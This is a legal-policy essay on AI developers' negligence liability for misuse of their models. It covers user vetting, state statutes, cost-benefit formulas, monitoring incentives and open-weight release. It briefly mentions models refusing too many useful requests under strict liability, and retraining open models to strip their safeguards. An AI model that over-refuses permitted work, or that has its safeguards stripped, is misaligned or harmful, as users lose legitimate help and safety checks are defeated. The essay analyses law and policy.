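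Anthropic and OpenAI both vet people who want their models' strongest hacking capabilities. If a competitor offered the same capabilities to anyone with an email address, a plaintiff could use the two companies' practice as evidence that the competitor was negligent. Neither company appears to require ID for an ordinary chat account, so a developer that doesn't require it either can currently cite custom in its defense. Custom is harder to establish for keeping banned users out, because companies reveal little about how well their systems do this.

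The date of the conduct also matters. OpenAI began verifying API customers in April 2025, the month of the Florida State University shooting, and Anthropic's ID checks and Project Glasswing came a year later. Today's vetting programmes are therefore weak evidence of what a careful company did in June 2025, when OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge shooter. The changes OpenAI made after that attack are even harder for the plaintiffs to use, because federal courts and most state courts do not admit a defendant's later safety measures to prove earlier negligence. Courts may admit them for other purposes, such as showing that a measure was feasible if the defendant denies it.

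Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, favours negligence because it puts the people who build AI systems under scrutiny. Under the usual standard of reasonable care, every developer would have to know the techniques in common use, and could not use the industry's slowness as an excuse. It would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few had put into practice.

But Choi also suggests that "customary care", the standard for doctors and lawyers, may fit AI better while practices are changing quickly. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of medicine is not negligent just because most doctors disagree with it. By the same reasoning, a developer that refused to collect passports on privacy grounds could defend itself by showing that a respectable part of the industry did the same.

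Customary care seems a risky standard for an industry with so few leading companies, because they could lower it by all doing little. Choi's version guards against this by letting courts condemn obviously unacceptable practices and by requiring experts to explain in court what the custom is. But those experts may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the big laboratories founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, which also depend on those laboratories for access to their models. These organisations therefore have good reasons not to testify against the laboratories.

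### A company's own policy

A developer's published rules could also serve as a standard. If OpenAI says it tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts, a plaintiff can ask the jury to judge the company by that statement.

Courts differ on whether juries may treat a company's breach of its own policy as evidence of negligence. In the K-Mart case, a Florida appeal court did not allow this. Many other courts let juries consider such policies but do not treat them as setting the legal standard. The Florida approach avoids punishing companies for promising more than the law requires, which could encourage them to write vaguer rules. But a policy can still help a plaintiff show that the company knew about a danger and thought a precaution was practical, even if the policy does not define reasonable care.

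### Breach of a safety statute

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute without an excuse counts as negligence, so the plaintiff does not have to prove what a careful company would have done. The statute must be meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. A law that prohibited giving unrestricted biology models to unverified users would be a good basis for such a claim, but no American statute of that kind appears to exist.

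California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws make developers disclose their precautions against misuse of highly dangerous capabilities, as Ramakrishnan notes, but neither requires them to check who their customers are.

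SB 53 turns part of a company's own policy into a legal duty. If a developer states in its framework that it vets everyone who uses its unrestricted biology model, and then gives access to someone it never vetted, it could violate the statute as well as its own promise. If that person used the model in an attack, anyone injured could argue negligence per se.

The argument would not help most of the people now suing OpenAI. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also covers only certain dangers, such as expert-level help with biological weapons. A shooting at a school or university would not normally qualify. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a court might also refuse to let private plaintiffs borrow its standard, as courts have usually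 refused with the Bank Secrecy Act.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have written a duty of reasonable care into statute. In an article published a few days before the governor vetoed the bill, Choi called that a step towards scrutinising the people responsible for AI systems. SB 53 mentions developers "taking due care" only in its findings, which impose no duty.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals with access more directly. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Its safety chapter's examples of suitable precautions include limiting API access to vetted users at first and not immediately publishing a model's weights. An American plaintiff could not base negligence per se on a voluntary European code, but if a company had signed it, the plaintiff could reasonably use it as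 evidence that the company knew of these precautions and that the industry considered them workable.

### What Congress might change

Congress could replace some or all of these state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. In July, two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

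Senate negotiators were considering a stronger proposal in September. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that their draft would make developers of the most advanced models design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model and would override state AI laws. The senators had not yet published a text. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

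The effect on entrustment claims depends largely on what "state AI laws" means. If the phrase covers only statutes such as SB 53, people could still sue for ordinary negligence, but if it also covers judge-made law, Congress could end claims like those over Tumbler Ridge. When Congress protected car rental companies and gun sellers in 2005, both statutes still allowed claims based on the supplier's own careless entrustment. That precedent is encouraging for plaintiffs, but Congress does not have to follow it. A new federal duty of care would also help them little if only the government could enforce it.

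### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures to adopt. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether the developer's access controls suited the model's risks. The bill lists authentication, authorisation, limits on how fast people can use the model, and monitoring of their use.

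Authentication can be as simple as a password, so the bill does not require ID checks. A plaintiff could argue that a password is too little for a model that can help design a pathogen, but the bill leaves that question to the court. The bill also treats channels for reporting harm and prompt investigation of reports as relevant to whether a model is defective. Under such a law, OpenAI's handling of Jane Doe's letter could therefore count against the company even if she did not prove what OpenAI knew about her former boyfriend.

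Under the bill, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, following industry custom would not by itself defeat a claim, and neither would complying with a regulation. A developer could not rely on the state of the art alone if its controls, safeguards or testing fell short of what the bill describes.

The bill would also cancel contract terms that make other businesses reimburse a frontier developer for its liability under the bill. OpenAI has such a term for organisations in its Daybreak programme for security workers. Without it, OpenAI would have more reason to vet those organisations, because it could no longer make them cover its liability for their misuse. The bill expressly preserves negligence claims, so a victim could plead negligent entrustment as well as a defective product.

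### Weighing cost against risk

When custom and statutes do not settle the question, courts can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), after an unattended barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

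Suppose a developer has 10,000 applicants for a high-risk tier and checking each one costs $2, for a total of $20,000. If the checks reduce the chance of a $1 billion loss by 1 in 10,000, they prevent $100,000 in expected losses, five times their cost. Skipping them would be negligent under the Hand formula.

Checking all of the developer's one billion ordinary users at the same price would cost $2 billion. Even if the checks reduced the chance of a $1 billion loss by 1 in 1,000, ten times the reduction in the first example, they would be worth only $1 million. Checks that were certain to prevent the whole loss would still cost twice as much as they saved. On these invented numbers, a developer that vets the high-risk tier but not ordinary users is acting reasonably.

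The $2 is only part of the burden, because checks also exclude honest people. If the developer wrongly turns away 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants, and each loses something worth $50, the burden rises from $20,000 to $120,000, and the checks cost more than they are worth. A quick appeal that corrects most of those mistakes could make the checks worthwhile again, so the case for vetting depends partly on a fair appeals process.

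Some controls on ordinary accounts are cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test. Checking 100 million new accounts against a list of banned users at a fifth of a cent each would cost a company $200,000. If the check lowered the chance of a killing by 5 percentage points, and a court would value the death at $10 million, the reduction would be worth $500,000. This is one reason the claim about Van Rootselaar's second account looks more promising than a claim that OpenAI should have investigated every user.

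Nobody knows the real probabilities, though, and a plaintiff and a defendant could each hire an expert to produce a favourable figure. Access controls also reduce the risk less as other models catch up, because a criminal rejected by one company can go elsewhere. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-weight models would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within 18 months. Jurors may never see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

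### Losses a company cannot pay

The formula counts the whole loss, but a company can lose no more than its assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose among three levels of precaution for a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from Ramakrishnan's figures.

| Precautions | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Average harm to society | Average loss of the company's own assets |
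|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive option, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of harm. But under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm even if it was careful, a purely selfish company would choose the basic option because it would cost the company $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced option and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

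Negligence can improve on this because a company that takes enough care pays no damages. If courts required the advanced precautions, the company would spend $50 million on them to avoid an average cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence for disasters of this size. But if courts required the comprehensive precautions, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid the same $60 million, and would do better to take the risk.

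### Negligence, strict liability or regulation first

Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because it covers situations that other kinds of liability miss. A model that works as designed can still be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a summary of the article in The ALI Adviser lists "targeted entrustments of non-defective models" among the routes to harm that negligence can reach. For example, a developer might consider a model too dangerous to release but give a copy to an outside tester. If a criminal insider at the tester steals it, and proper checks would have revealed the problem, the developer could be liable for negligence. Product liability would not apply because the developer had not sold or commercially distributed the model.

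Negligence also lets courts take a model's benefits into account. Under strict liability, a developer would pay whenever someone misused its model, even if it had vetted that person properly. Ramakrishnan fears that developers would respond by making their models refuse too many useful requests.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence covers only missing precautions, so it cannot address dangers that no known precaution would prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model at all can be negligent if the remaining risk is too high. Ramakrishnan seems right about access, because a company that cannot find a safe way to vet customers for a dangerous tool can decide not to offer it.

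But Ramakrishnan does not think negligence law is enough. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI and said detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and Ramakrishnan now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt, with independent experts or officials checking their work. A company that already faces ruin over one disaster may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, and a later lawsuit cannot prevent that.

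Ramakrishnan also suggests stricter liability rules for legislatures to consider. One would apply if a developer caused a catastrophe after omitting a specific precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented it. The developer could owe extra damages, and its directors could have to pay personally. This rule would give custom far more force than § 13 does, because a single careful competitor could set the standard. It might push slower companies to copy good vetting programmes, but also expensive ones that do little.

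Regulation seems better suited to setting general identity checks, while liability seems better suited to cases where a company was warned about a particular person. California's courts left it to the legislature to decide how far rental companies must investigate drivers, and they would have even more reason to defer if a check affected a billion people's privacy. A legislature can also apply the same threshold to every company. But a regulator cannot read every letter from a frightened former partner, so someone harmed because a company ignored such a letter needs a way to sue.

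### The incentive not to look

Under both negligent entrustment and ordinary negligence, learning about dangerous users can increase a company's liability. Suppose that without monitoring, dangerous users of a service commit 20 attacks a year. The victim of each attack has a 2 percent chance of winning $10 million, because the company knew nothing about the attacker, so the company expects to pay $4 million. If it starts monitoring, it prevents 15 of the attacks, but its files now contain warnings about the other five attackers. Those victims have a 60 percent chance of winning, so the company expects to pay $30 million, more than seven times what it would without monitoring.

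These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Ramakrishnan compares it to lawsuits over toxic substances, in which manufacturers have had reasons not to test their own products. Evidence that a company knew about a danger can also expose it to punitive damages, which are added to compensation as punishment. Regulators force many other industries to test their products anyway, but they put less pressure on AI developers to do so.

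One reply is that courts could treat the failure to monitor as itself negligent. Each of the 20 victims in the example might then also have a 60 percent chance of winning, and the company would expect to pay $120 million without monitoring and $30 million with it. This reply works for ordinary negligence and for entrustment under a "should know" test. It is weaker under a "reason to know" test, although a court could still borrow the rule against self-blinding from export control and treat a deliberate decision not to look as knowledge.

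Monitoring also gives a company a defence. If a reviewer reads a flagged conversation, notes that it is a scene from a novel and leaves the account open, the note is evidence of care. The victims' 60 percent chance in the example is based on the assumption that the company often handled its warnings badly. Companies also have reasons to monitor that are unrelated to lawsuits, such as catching competitors that copy their models. A large developer is therefore unlikely to stop monitoring altogether, but it might still avoid tests or reviews whose results could embarrass it in court.

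Legislatures could reduce the incentive further. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers keep safety records, including logs of how their models behave, for at least six years. If a developer could not produce the relevant records, the court could assume that the records would have counted against the developer. Deleting evidence would be risky, but developers would have to store sensitive information for years. Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages for companies that fail to discover or disclose the harm they cause. Immunity for reporting dangerous users, similar to the immunity banks have, would help less, because a later victim could still sue.

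Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem, because a company would still avoid evidence that its model had caused a particular injury, and juries would still award higher damages against a company that had known about the danger.

### Publishing a model's weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over them, and § 308 and § 390 fit such a release poorly. A plaintiff would therefore have to show that publishing the weights was itself careless.

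The plaintiff could point out that anyone with modest technical skill can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Choi thinks developers have a stronger argument that harm was unforeseeable when someone else has retrained the model and it behaves very differently. That argument is weak when the retraining removes safeguards, because the industry knows this happens. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer would remain the manufacturer if it should have known that releasing the weights would allow the change.

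A careful developer would therefore test a version of the model with its safeguards removed before deciding to publish it. Even then, the developer may underestimate the danger, because people often find cheap ways to improve a model after its release. The developer could instead host the model first and watch how people misuse it, or give the weights only to vetted researchers. These options cost little, but they delay the benefits of openness.

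The benefits of open release can be large. Outside researchers often need the weights to study how a model works, and defenders can use an open model to find flaws in their own software. Open release may also prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Ramakrishnan thinks that once many powerful models are available, publishing even one with strong hacking abilities may often do more good than harm. A court should therefore ask how much the release added to the tools criminals could already use. Publishing a model weaker than several existing open ones adds very little risk, but publishing the first that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen could add a great deal.

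Proving that the model contributed to an attack would be difficult without logs. Ramakrishnan warns that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose open release, because a victim of a cyberattack can more easily trace a hosted model. Under negligence, a developer that chooses the riskier kind of release without a good reason is at least more likely to be found careless. Courts also sometimes relax proof of causation when the negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. But the plaintiff would still need some evidence that the attacker used this model and not another.

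A plaintiff would also need a precedent for a duty that does not depend on a known recipient. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that someone who keeps anthrax must guard against its theft and criminal use, even without knowing who might steal it. If a laboratory must lock up anthrax, a developer arguably should not publish a model that makes anthrax much easier to produce. The comparison is much less persuasive for a general model that millions of people use for ordinary work.
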